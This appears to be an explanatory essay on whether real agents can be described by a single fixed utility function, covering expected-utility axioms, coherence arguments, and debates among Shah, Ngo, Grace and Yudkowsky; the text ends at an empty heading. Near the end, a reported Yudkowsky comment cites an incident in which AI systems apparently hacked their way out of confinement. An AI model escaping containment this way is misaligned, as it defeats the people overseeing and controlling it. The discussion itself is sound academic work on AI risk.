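# Can real agents be described by a single fixed utility function over world or agent states?

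## What the claim says and what a utility function is

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Agents often cannot be sure which outcome an option will bring. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists commonly model people as if they choose the option with the highest expected utility, and researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have adopted the same model.

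How well the model fits real agents depends a good deal on what the outcomes are. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, DragonGod (2023) argued that one common version of the model fits hardly anything. The post introduced the term "strong coherence". Informally, a strongly coherent system has immutable terminal goals, which it wants for their own sake and never stops wanting. More formally, its decisions come close to choosing the action that maximises the expected value of "a single fixed utility function over states". The definition also covers agents that choose a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation they could meet.

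In this claim, "fixed" means that the same function applies at all times and in all contexts. "Single" leaves aside models in which several utility functions share control of one agent, which DragonGod did not want to attack at that point. "Over states" limits the outcomes to snapshots, without the path that led to them. An earlier draft said "a simple unitary utility function", which DragonGod changed after a reader found it confusing. With both wordings, DragonGod was worried that a sufficiently convoluted function makes everything a utility maximiser. But the new wording doesn't require the function to be simple, so on a strict reading the claim now denies that even a very complicated function over states could describe a real agent.

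DragonGod asserted that neither humans nor any other animals have strong coherence, and that deep learning is unlikely to produce it. In DragonGod's view, real agents instead have "values", meaning contextual influences on decisions. This idea comes from shard theory, an account of how learning systems acquire what they care about. DragonGod described the post as low-confidence speculation and called for experiments, but reported none.

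Its main evidence comes from evolution. Fear, play, friendship and love helped mammals survive and reproduce, yet mammals seem to value these things for their own sake. That is a good reason to doubt that evolution gave animals the single goal of reproducing, but a weaker reason to doubt that a utility function describes them, since one fixed function could include separate terms for play, friendship and so on.

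In a second post, in April 2023, DragonGod also argued that natural selection and the training of neural networks both build systems by search, and that such systems end up with malleable values, which they would not want to trade for immutable ones. DragonGod stated the claim most clearly in the comments, in reply to a reader who had suggested that an agent might value something fixed but too big to fit inside its mind. DragonGod answered that there is no single fixed utility function over agent states, however large, that describes the behaviour of humans or sophisticated animals. A utility function over agent histories always exists, because one can assign positive utility to whatever action the agent took and zero to every other, but DragonGod considered a definition that permits this useless.

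The reader then noticed that "states" could mean either agent states, which are snapshots of the agent itself (its hunger or memory, for example), or world states, which are snapshots of the agent's surroundings. The claim therefore has more than one version, and evidence against one may not refute another. The reader thought utility functions over world states were richer but still inadequate.

### From a ranking to a number

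A utility function starts from a ranking. Suppose a person prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and an apple to a cherry. Assigning 3 to the apple, 2 to the banana and 1 to the cherry represents her preferences, because the fruit she prefers always has the higher number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a utility function exists for a finite set of options if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

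Now change one preference, so that she prefers the cherry to the apple. A utility function u over fruits would have to satisfy

u(apple) > u(banana) > u(cherry) > u(apple),

and the apple's number would have to be larger than itself. No assignment of numbers to fruits can manage that. She is also open to exploitation. Holding the apple, she would pay a cent to swap it for the cherry, another cent to swap the cherry for the banana, and a third to get back the apple she started with. Decision theorists call this a money pump and use it to argue that preferences ought to be transitive.

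Preferences can form a cycle even when each comparison makes sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer who compares three cars in pairs, judging one pair on speed, the next on safety and the last on beauty, because a different feature stands out each time. The buyer may then prefer the first car to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

Whether an agent's preferences are complete depends on what we mean by a preference. If preferences are simply choices, they are complete, because the agent must pick something. If they are judgements, completeness is doubtful, because many people could not say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. With animals and machines, observers can mostly see only choices, so tests based on those choices can reveal violations of transitivity but not of completeness.

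The numbers 3, 2 and 1 show only the order of the fruits, so 300, 2 and 1 would do just as well. This makes their averages meaningless. Suppose one gamble has equal chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has equal chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

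Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries, options that yield outcomes with known probabilities, to measure the distances between outcomes. Suppose a traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. She is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that leads to Cardiff with some probability and otherwise to Amsterdam, and the probability is adjusted until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the relative distances between outcomes are fixed. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and 4 if they are set at 1 and 5.

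This procedure assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that from four axioms about preferences between lotteries. Completeness and transitivity are two of them, and the others are:

- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives A with that same probability and C otherwise.

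Continuity implies that a small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. Some people object to this, though they would take a small risk of death by crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar note.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u over outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … ,

where the lottery L gives outcome O₁ with probability p₁, and so on. The proof generalises the traveller's case. Give the best outcome 1 and the worst 0. By continuity, each other outcome matches some lottery between best and worst, and its chance of the best outcome becomes that outcome's utility. By independence, one can replace every prize in a complicated lottery with its matching best-or-worst lottery, and the agent will not mind. What remains is one large lottery between best and worst, and its chance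 of the best outcome is the weighted average of the utilities. The agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

The theorem takes the probabilities as given, which suits casino games with known odds better than it suits natural environments. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved that both probabilities and utilities can be derived from an agent's preferences if those preferences satisfy further axioms.

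### What the function ranges over

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires a finite set of outcomes and lotteries over them, but it doesn't specify what an outcome is. Outcomes could be fruits, cities or entire lives. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states the theorem using trajectories, or whole courses of events, as an example. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, likewise assign a utility to each possible history of an agent's interaction with its environment. On the content of goals, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the related point that expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. Saying that an agent has or lacks a utility function therefore tells us little unless we also specify the function's domain, the set of things it assigns utilities to.

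Take a person who drinks coffee when she is tired and tea when she is rested. Let the domain be drinks. Her tired mornings require u(coffee) > u(tea), and her rested mornings require the reverse, so no fixed function over drinks fits her. Now let the domain be pairs of drink and tiredness:

u(coffee, tired) = 1, u(tea, tired) = 0,
u(coffee, rested) = 0, u(tea, rested) = 1.

This function never changes, and it fits her choice every morning. In Savage's terms, her ranking of drinks violates state neutrality, the axiom that learning the state of the world should not change the ranking of outcomes. Including tiredness in the outcome removes the conflict.

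Her choices each morning show that she prefers coffee to tea when tired and tea to coffee when rested. The four numbers also compare being tired with coffee to being rested with tea, but her choices give no evidence for that comparison because she never gets to choose how tired she is.

Her neighbour alternates between coffee and tea each day, however he has slept. He makes opposite choices on two mornings when he is equally tired, so a utility function over drink and tiredness doesn't fit his behaviour. A function that also takes yesterday's drink into account fits perfectly if it assigns 1 to a drink that differs from yesterday's and 0 to a repeat. Its domain now includes part of his history. A full history is the whole sequence of states, observations and actions up to a given time.

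| Domain | What an outcome records | A drinker it can fit |
|---|---|---|
| World states | The drink in the cup | Always chooses coffee |
| Agent states | How alert the drinker feels | Chooses whatever leaves her most alert |
| World and agent states together | The drink and the drinker's tiredness | Coffee when tired, tea when rested |
| Histories | Today's drink and all earlier ones | Alternates from day to day |

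The coffee drinker is a problem for DragonGod's argument. Her taste for coffee is clearly a contextual influence, since she has it only when she is tired. Yet a single fixed utility function over states describes her if the states include her tiredness. Dependence on context counts against strong coherence only when the state leaves out the relevant context.

If the neighbour remembers what he drank yesterday, that memory is part of his present state, so a function over agent states can describe him after all. An agent with a complete memory would have its entire history in its state, and there would be no difference between states and histories. Restricting the function to states therefore rules something out only if we also specify what a state may contain, which DragonGod's definition doesn't do.

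Another objection is that states are too narrow a domain. A commenter under *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, another LessWrong post, argued that human values concern entire world histories, because people would prevent past suffering if they could. But enlarging the domain makes a fit easier to find and less informative. Even the fruit cycle disappears if "an apple when the alternative was a banana" and "an apple when the alternative was a cherry" count as different outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the worry that expected utility theory then becomes unfalsifiable, and one reply is that a description of someone's preferences should trade fit against simplicity.

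### Computing utilities and behaving as if one did

An agent might compute utilities, meaning that some process inside it assigns numbers to outcomes and compares them. It might only behave as if it did. Or perhaps it ought to maximise expected utility, whether or not it does now. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The coffee drinker need not compute anything, because a habit triggered by tiredness would produce the same behaviour. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives the existence of a utility function from an agent's preferences, but doesn't specify how the agent makes choices. Another encyclopedia's entry, also titled *Decision Theory*, treats expected utility maximisation as a way to assess the results of decision procedures rather than a procedure that anyone must follow. Literal computation is also implausible for large domains.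 *Math for AI safety* says a serious drawback of the classical picture is that agents would have to maximise over an exponentially large space of trajectories.

Money pumps bear on whether agents ought to maximise utility, which is a question about rationality. Even if agents ought to, that alone is no reason to expect that a starling does. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, notes that economists use expected utility theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices, and a theory can do one of these tasks well and another badly. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, go further and argue that theorems of this type can neither establish what an agent's utilities are nor justify the rule that one should maximise them.

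DragonGod's posts contain all three strands. Immutable terminal goals sound like something inside the agent, while the formal definition concerns how well a description fits the agent's decisions. In the second post, DragonGod also asks readers whether they would take a pill that turned them into expected utility maximisers. DragonGod would not, and many readers may agree. Refusing the pill shows what people want to become, but it leaves open whether some utility function already describes their choices.

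Observation can test only the formal definition, and that definition also needs more than a fit to past behaviour. Another commenter under *What are we assuming about utility functions?* pointed out that an "as if" function helps to predict an AI system only if there is some guarantee that it is stable, and that stability is hard to establish. If the coffee drinker's function is stable, anyone who knows how she slept can predict tomorrow's cup. A function that simply assigns a 1 to every cup she has drunk so far fits her past just as well but predicts nothing.

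## Why a twitching robot maximises some utility function over histories

We can write a utility function that assigns a 1 to whatever an agent did, however senseless its actions. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, used this fact against a common argument about advanced AI, a version of which came from the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument starts from coherence arguments, which include money pumps and theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. These suggest that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes things it values. A superintelligent agent would notice such waste at least as well as people can, so it should look to people like an expected utility maximiser. Many researchers consider such maximisers dangerous. Shah replied that everything looks like an expected utility maximiser, including systems with no goals.

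### A function that fits every policy

Suppose we know an agent's whole policy, so that for every history h we know which action it would take next. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h,
U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

The agent receives a utility of 1 at every step, the maximum possible. Any policy that acts differently at some step receives 0 there. The agent's own policy therefore maximises total utility, whatever that policy is.

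Shah gave three examples: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent whose policy assigns one randomly chosen action to each history. None of them seems to want anything, yet each maximises a utility function over histories, and nobody can exploit them.

In the comments, Shah settled on a more concrete robot, a random number generator connected to motors. Say the generator produces a 0 or a 1 each second, and the robot twitches on a 1 and rests on a 0. We can treat the numbers as observations, so they are part of the history. After a history that ends in a 1, U assigns 1 to twitching and 0 to resting, and after a history that ends in a 0 it does the reverse. If the first four numbers are 1, 1, 0 and 1, the robot twitches twice, rests and twitches again, which scores 4. A robot that twitched every second would score 3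 by the same function.

If we leave the numbers out of the history, the robot sometimes twitches and sometimes rests after the same history. No utility function that ranks one action above the other can fit this behaviour, because the robot would often be choosing the worse action, so the function must rank them equally. The simplest function that ranks all actions equally assigns 0 to every history, and every other agent maximises it too, because no action is worse than any other.

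Constant utility functions pose a problem for DragonGod's claim. They are fixed and can be defined over world states as easily as over histories, so every agent, strictly speaking, maximises one. The claim is interesting only if we also require the function to rank the agent's choices above the alternatives it rejected. For that, we need some sign that the agent was not indifferent, such as its giving something up to get what it chose.

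Shah's function has a gap, which a co-author of an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed out in the comments. Imagine a robot whose policy is to pull out its own plug in the first second, when it could otherwise run for ten. Following the policy earns 1 and ends the run. Staying plugged in earns 0 in the first second but leaves nine more, and in each of them the robot can do what the policy prescribes from there and earn 1. The deviation wins by 9 to 1, so the policy doesn't maximise U after all. The correction is to keep utility at 0 after any deviation:

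U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would have taken every action in h and would now take a,
U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

Pulling the plug now earns 1, while staying plugged in earns 0. Shah answered that he had assumed an endless run, where either version works because no deviation can make the run longer.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem permits this because most of its axioms concern lotteries, and there are no lotteries if we know exactly which history each policy leads to. The main remaining requirement is that preferences be transitive, which an observer can satisfy by ranking the history that happened above all the others.

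Shah later described the theorem as a way to compress a description of choices. Listing an agent's choices among ten outcomes takes 45 entries, one for each pair, but if its preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, ten utilities still determine every choice between them. When the outcomes are histories, the theorem provides little compression. In one minute, a robot that either twitches or rests each second has more than a billion billion possible sequences of movements, and the utility function needs a number for each. We can fill in those numbers quickly only if we already have the policy.

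Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, made a similar point about prediction. One computer program could predict a constantly twitching robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly. Another could model the whole world, assign utility 1 to the actual consequences of the twitches and 0 to any others, and pick the movement with the highest expected utility. The second program would be longer but predict no better. Fernandez suggested calling a system goal-directed when the utility description is the shorter one. This is one of several ways to make such descriptions informative.

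This robot differs from one that wants to twitch as much as possible, though the two are easy to confuse. A capable robot that wanted to twitch would guard its battery because it could not keep twitching without power, whereas the random robot lets anyone take the battery away. A function that counts twitches may fit a constantly twitching robot perfectly well until someone tries to take its battery. That function predicts that the robot will resist, so the attempt would test it. The function U doesn't predict whether the robot will resist until we know whether its policy includes resisting. If the robot stops twitching, we say that U assigned a 1 to stopping at exactly that moment.

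Shah thought intelligence doesn't rule out such agents, because an agent could in principle predict the world very accurately and never use its predictions to choose actions. He agreed that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about builders that doesn't follow from the theorems. He also expected an agent that explicitly computes utilities to pursue goals most of the time, because a machine can explicitly represent only a fairly simple function. His argument therefore concerns agents that merely behave as if they maximised a utility function.

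### Telling outcomes apart by their past

The philosopher James Dreier had made much the same argument in *Rational preference*, a paper on decision theory. Shah read it after writing his post and said it had basically all of the post's technical content. The paper is about fine individuation, which means treating two outcomes as different whenever anything about them differs, including what else the agent could have chosen.

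Suppose a woman chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday, and Z over X on Wednesday. This looks like the fruit cycle. But Monday's Y and Tuesday's Y are available on different days and against different alternatives. If we count them as different outcomes, and do the same with X and Z, her choices were

X₁ over Y₁, Y₂ over Z₂, Z₃ over X₃.

These six outcomes are all different, so assigning utility 1 to X₁, Y₂ and Z₃ and 0 to the others fits all three choices.

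Dreier concluded that behaviour cannot reveal intransitive preferences. To find a cycle, we would have to know how an agent ranks "X when the alternative is Y" against "X when the alternative is Z". The agent can never face that choice, because if we offered it both options, the alternative to each would be the other. Dreier called such preferences impractical.

He saw that this threatens to make the axioms trivial, so he proposed asking her which outcomes are the same to her. If she says that Monday's X and Wednesday's X are, we may conclude that her preferences are inconsistent. That seems reasonable for people who answer honestly, but it doesn't help with a starling or a robot. Anyone who tests animals or machines therefore has to decide which differences between outcomes count, and a critic can always dispute the decision.

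Dreier also considered it misleading to say that decision theory tells people to maximise expected utility, because people who violate the axioms have no utility function to maximise and those who obey them are already maximising one. He preferred to advise people to attend to the axioms, since they can act on that advice.

### States, trajectories and memory

Perhaps a utility function over states would rule out more behaviour than one over histories. Ngo (2019) examined this possibility in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. He noted that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single moment, between mutually exclusive outcomes. Yudkowsky's argument concerns behaviour observed over time. Applying the axioms to such behaviour requires defining the outcomes, and Ngo tried two definitions.

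One definition uses world states. The agent is coherent if some fixed function u over states explains all its choices, in the sense that it always takes the action with the highest expected value. The value V of a state s is its own utility plus whatever the agent can expect from there:

V(s) = u(s) + the highest expected V of the next state, over all available actions.

This equation is a standard tool in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The other definition uses world trajectories, each covering all events from the beginning of the universe to its end.

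Ngo's example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. She could have stayed put each time, and she would rather keep her money. If the outcomes are the states of being in each city, her payments imply

V(San Jose) > V(San Francisco),
V(Berkeley) > V(San Jose),
V(San Francisco) > V(Berkeley).

No numbers satisfy all three, so she is incoherent. If the outcomes are trajectories, she likes round trips and paid $150 for one. On that definition, no series of choices is incoherent. Yudkowsky treats trips like hers as incoherent, so he must have had something like states in mind. But no theorem proves that an agent's utilities must be defined over states, and Ngo knew of no compelling argument that capable agents would come to care only about states.

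Ngo found three problems with the definition that uses states. No theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time either. People change what they want, and blackmail or brain damage can also change it. Ngo was willing to set this aside for very capable AI, which would have good reason to protect its utility function from change, but for humans and animals, a fixed utility function remains a substantial assumption.

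Utility functions over states also fail to capture some ordinary goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. By the final year, no record may survive of who read it in the earlier years, so the state of the world then may not determine whether she succeeded. Shah suggested to Ngo the similar case of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Functions over states could capture such goals if the present state of the universe contains its entire past, as the reversibility of physical laws would imply. Ngo answered that if we count such microscopic traces, functions over states run into the same problems as functions over trajectories.

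Ngo's remaining problem is that the traveller never returns to quite the same state, because she is older and remembers the trip. If San Francisco with those memories counts as a different state from San Francisco without them, her choices no longer form a cycle, and the definition based on states rules out as little behaviour as the one based on trajectories. People usually ignore such details. Most of us would call someone inconsistent if she refused an ice cream and accepted the same offer a second later, even though she would then have an ice cream and remember refusing one. Ngo concluded that coherence is meaningful only if we sort outcomes by the features that humans consider important, and no theorem identifies those features.

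He later added a note saying he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the post's general argument. His doubts matter less for the point about memory, which depends only on the fact that nobody returns from a trip unchanged.

That point can be made exact. Let m be the memory of an agent that forgets nothing. After each step, its new memory consists of the old one plus the latest observation and action:

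new m = (old m, observation, action).

If the memory starts out empty, m is always identical to the history so far. Now define a utility function over these memories:

u(m) = 1 if the policy would have taken every action recorded in m,
u(m) = 0 otherwise.

This function never changes and is defined only over agent states. The agent's own policy scores 1 after every step, and any other policy scores 0 from its first deviation onwards. So for an agent with complete memory, a function over agent states can fit anything that a function over histories can, and DragonGod's contrast between the two domains does not hold.

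Because people and animals forget, the restriction to agent states has some force. A robot with three bits of memory has only eight possible memories, so among any nine moments at least two must share one. If the rest of the robot is also the same at both moments, an observer can compare what it chose each time, as with the fruits. Ngo allowed that memory loss might produce an exception to his claim that states never repeat. But a human brain has far too many possible states for us to wait for an exact repetition. A biologist who says that a bird was in the same state on two mornings means that it was about equally hungry, and a utility function over hunger can fail to describe the bird's choices even though one over its complete state might not.

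One could avoid the problem by leaving memory out of the state, as reinforcement learning models usually do. Ngo thought this would make sensible behaviour look irrational. For example, someone who walks to a shop to see whether it is open, finds it closed and walks home ends up where she started, and the purpose of the walk is evident only from her memory.

Another option, suggested by a commenter under Shah's post, is to define states so that they contain no log of the agent's actions. The commenter thought the construction would then fail. Shah replied that he wanted to know why an AI system should have preferences over world states in the first place. He thought there were reasons to expect such preferences, but that those reasons were facts about how people build AI. *A simple toy coherence theorem* is stricter than the commenter's proposal and assigns value only to the state at one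 final time.

### Whether anything pushes agents towards goals

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted that every behaviour fits some utility function but thought that people had concluded too much from this. Coherence arguments can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. She also pointed out that an observer may be able to rationalise an agent's behaviour even when the agent's actual preferences conflict. Her example is Alex, a creature that twitches on the ground. Shah's function fits Alex's behaviour perfectly, but if the twitching fails to satisfy some of Alex's preferences, and Alex can notice and correct the problem, Alex will change and may stop twitching.

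In a more realistic example, an AI assistant signs its owner up for a gym membership at $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less access than the $5 membership gave. Some function over histories ranks this sequence above all others. But if the assistant actually wants its owner to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change, because it is giving away money for nothing.

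Grace described three ways in which such waste might lead to more coherent agents: the agent might reform itself, its makers might reform it, or more coherent agents might outcompete it. She guessed that reform would usually leave an agent's preferences close to what they were. For example, a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. Most AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money or points, so on her account they would become better at getting those, and hardly any would end up wanting one exact series of twitches.

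In another of her examples, which bears directly on DragonGod's claim, a creature values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. It is under no internal pressure to change, since its preferences don't conflict, though its owner might want to change it if she would never give up fifteen blue balls for a red one on a Tuesday. The creature's preferences depend on context, like the coffee drinker's, and one fixed function over balls and days describes them. So even a strong force towards coherence could leave an agent's decisions dependent on context in many ways.

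Grace's argument depends on preferences that exist apart from behaviour, and she admitted that it isn't obvious what they would be. She compared two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees. The comparison shows that inner conflict can be real and can predict later behaviour, but not how to find it in an animal or a neural network. Grace also didn't know how strong the force towards coherence was, and noted that hundreds of thousands of years had not been enough to make humans coherent. I take that as evidence that the force is weak, at least in biological evolution.

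Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who reviewed Shah's post, agreed that the theorems don't imply goals but thought he had misread Yudkowsky. On her reading, Yudkowsky meant that if an agent is goal-directed, expected utility maximisation is the right mathematical model for it. She conceded that even this has little content unless we restrict the utility function, and she wanted researchers to look for better assumptions than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Shah replied to such critics that he had said the arguments for AI risk rest on intuitions and that no theorem proves them, not that they were wrong.

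Yudkowsky responded in a 2026 comment under the post. He imagined training an AI system by grading later outcomes. A system that pays for circular trades, like the fruit swaps, ends up with less and gets a lower grade, so training removes the habit. In his view, natural selection does the same to organisms, which is why most animals behave in daily life as if they ranked their desires. One can always invent a preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would eliminate it. As evidence, he cited an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in which, by his account, AI systems had hacked their way out of confinement. He argued that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do that.

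Another commenter answered that the case for dangerous AI has to show first that the agent cares about outcomes, and second that a highly capable agent that cares about outcomes will be dangerous. Shah's point was that coherence arguments don't supply the first step. Yudkowsky's account of training does, and the commenter accepted it as a valid argument, especially for systems that learn from tasks with checkable results. But that account is a premise about how people train AI, and it could be false of some systems.

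The same commenter illustrated the gap with a classroom stock market in which the pupils don't care about ending up with play money and only want prices to show funny numbers. Such a market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Someone objected that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to more coherent players. That is true if a few pupils want the money, but this again assumes something about what agents care about. A commenter under the LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* noted that money pumps depend on a similar assumption, that past trades don't affect what the agent wants next.

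Yudkowsky's argument is convincing when going in circles worsens something that the training measures. A delivery robot that circles the block arrives late and gets a lower grade. If it twitches an idle finger on the way, it arrives just as early, so grading it on punctuality would not train the twitch away. Training can also reward the path itself. A cleaning robot that earns points for visiting every room exactly once has to keep track of where it has been, so a utility function over its present location alone would not describe what it learns to do.

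## What would count as evidence for or against a utility function

A utility function that fits whatever an agent does can never be wrong, and Dreier and Shah showed that such a function is easy to construct. To test a utility function, we have to know in advance which choices would refute it. To help with this, we should name the function's domain before we see the choices, use the function to predict choices we didn't fit it to, define it with fewer numbers than a list of the choices would contain, and ask what the agent would do in situations that have not come up.

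### Naming the domain first

Suppose someone claims that a fixed utility function over drinks describes a neighbour who alternates between coffee and tea. The claim fails on the second morning, when the neighbour switches drinks. If its defender may then add yesterday's drink to the domain, and later the weather and the day of the week, no sequence of drinks can refute the claim. Someone who names the domain in advance can still try a richer one afterwards, but needs new choices to test it on.

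The agent may also divide up the world differently from the observer. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, calls the agent's division its state space and argues that it determines which problem the agent is solving. Her example is a game of tic-tac-toe between two friends, only one of whom has played before. The experienced player thinks about the board and the overall score, because people take more risks when they are ahead. The novice also watches her opponent's face for a wince. An observer who has named board positions as the domain will see the novice make different moves on the same board, and may wrongly conclude that she has no stable goal. A failed test therefore counts against functions over the named domain, but a function over another domain might still succeed.

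Aronowitz cites the philosopher Johanna Thoma's point that inferring preferences from choices requires an assumption about what the agent sees as its options. This is less of a problem when the experimenter sets the options, as in budget tests, where people divide money between goods, than when the choice is open-ended, such as what to do tomorrow.

### When two outcomes may count as different

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. One of his examples, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote at length, is a dinner guest who sees one last apple in the fruit basket. She would like it, but out of politeness she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples,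 she would have taken one. A function over apples and nothing would have to satisfy

u(nothing) > u(apple) when there is one apple,
u(apple) > u(nothing) when there are two.

No fixed function can do both. Her choice shows menu dependence, which means the preference between two options changes when someone adds or removes a third.

We can remove the conflict by counting the last apple as a different outcome from an apple with another left in the basket:

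u(apple, another left) = 2, u(nothing) = 1, u(last apple) = 0.

Without a limit, the same move would excuse any choices. The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different when, and only when, something about them gives a rational person grounds for preferring one. The guest's choice passes this test because taking the last apple leaves none for anyone else, which is a sensible reason to prefer the other apple.

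*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) gives one case where the rule should let us split an outcome and one where it should not. Maurice, Broome's own example, prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly when he could go mountaineering. If it really would be cowardly, the rule lets us split "home" into two outcomes, and the cycle disappears. Herb is choosing shares and cares only about his return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. His return on Fiat doesn't depend on which other shares he could have bought, so the rule doesn't let us split "Fiat", and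 his preferences remain cyclical.

Filipović doubts that the rule can settle harder cases. Suppose Maurice would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so if he had turned down a trip there. To decide whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to split "home", we have to know whether the feeling makes the evening worse in a way that counts, which is what the rule was supposed to tell us. And if silliness counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred does not.

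The rule also requires us to judge some preferences irrational in isolation. Broome thought this was unavoidable, and in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) he used it against moderate followers of David Hume, who criticise only combinations of preferences, such as cycles, and never a single preference. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, defends the moderate Humeans, arguing that decision theory assumes the description of a problem captures everything relevant to the agent and does not address whether that description is legitimate. This may answer Broome's objection, but someone testing a utility function still has to decide how to describe the problem.

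The difficulty is greater with animals, because it isn't clear what would make a frog's preference rational. A biologist could instead ask whether a difference between two outcomes affects the animal's survival or reproduction. A difference in hunger would count, since a meal is worth more to a starving animal. But this rule differs from Broome's, and it would exclude any taste that does the animal no good.

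Bossert and Suzumura write the norm down separately, which lets them avoid judging preferences. They list pairs of a menu and an option the norm forbids on that menu. The guest's list has one entry, which forbids taking the apple when the menu is one apple or nothing. We then require only that she likes what she chose at least as much as everything else the norm permitted. With one apple, the norm permitted only taking nothing, so her choice reveals no preference. With two, she preferred an apple to nothing, so one ranking fits both choices.

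Their framework allows almost any list of forbidden options. If we write the list after seeing the choices, we can forbid every option the agent turned down, and any behaviour will fit. If we write it beforehand, the guest can prove us wrong by taking the last apple, or by taking nothing from a full basket.

Menu dependence can also arise because the options give the agent information, with no norm involved and no change in the outcomes. In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and he accepts. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, he stays at home. Suppose his utilities are 10 for tea in a house without drugs, 5 for staying at home, 2 for tea in a house with drugs, and 0 for taking cocaine. If he thinks there is a 10% chance of drugs in the house, the expected utility of tea is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so he goes. Once he is offered cocaine,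 he is sure there are drugs in the house, so the expected utility of tea falls to 2 and he stays at home. Only his beliefs have changed, so a single utility function explains both choices. We therefore have to check whether the menu was informative before concluding from menu dependence that an agent lacks a fixed utility function.

### Predicting new choices from few numbers

The guest's function uses three numbers to describe two choices, so a list of the choices would have been shorter. The function becomes useful only if it also covers choices we didn't use to construct it. If politeness explains why she left the last apple, she should also leave the last pear and the last slice of cake, and the same three numbers might describe her choices at twenty dinners.

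Mamou recounts another of Sen's examples, in which a guest picks one of two desserts and her host gets the other. She picks a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the big apple and the small one, she politely takes the small one. A utility function with a penalty for taking the last item doesn't predict this, because there is always one dessert left. We could add another penalty for taking the bigger of two similar things. But if every new dinner needs another penalty, the function will soon be as long as a list of her choices, and we will have little reason to expect it to predict the next one.

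Description length can also favour one domain over another. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes Alice, who refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. A utility function over the world explains this easily, because the simulation would not change the world in the ways she wants. A function over her observations can produce the same refusal, but only if it assigns an extremely low utility to the observation of entering the simulation. Both functions fit her behaviour, and the post argues for the first because it needs no such special entry. The post also notes that there is not yet an agreed way to measure how complex these descriptions are.

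### Allowing for noise

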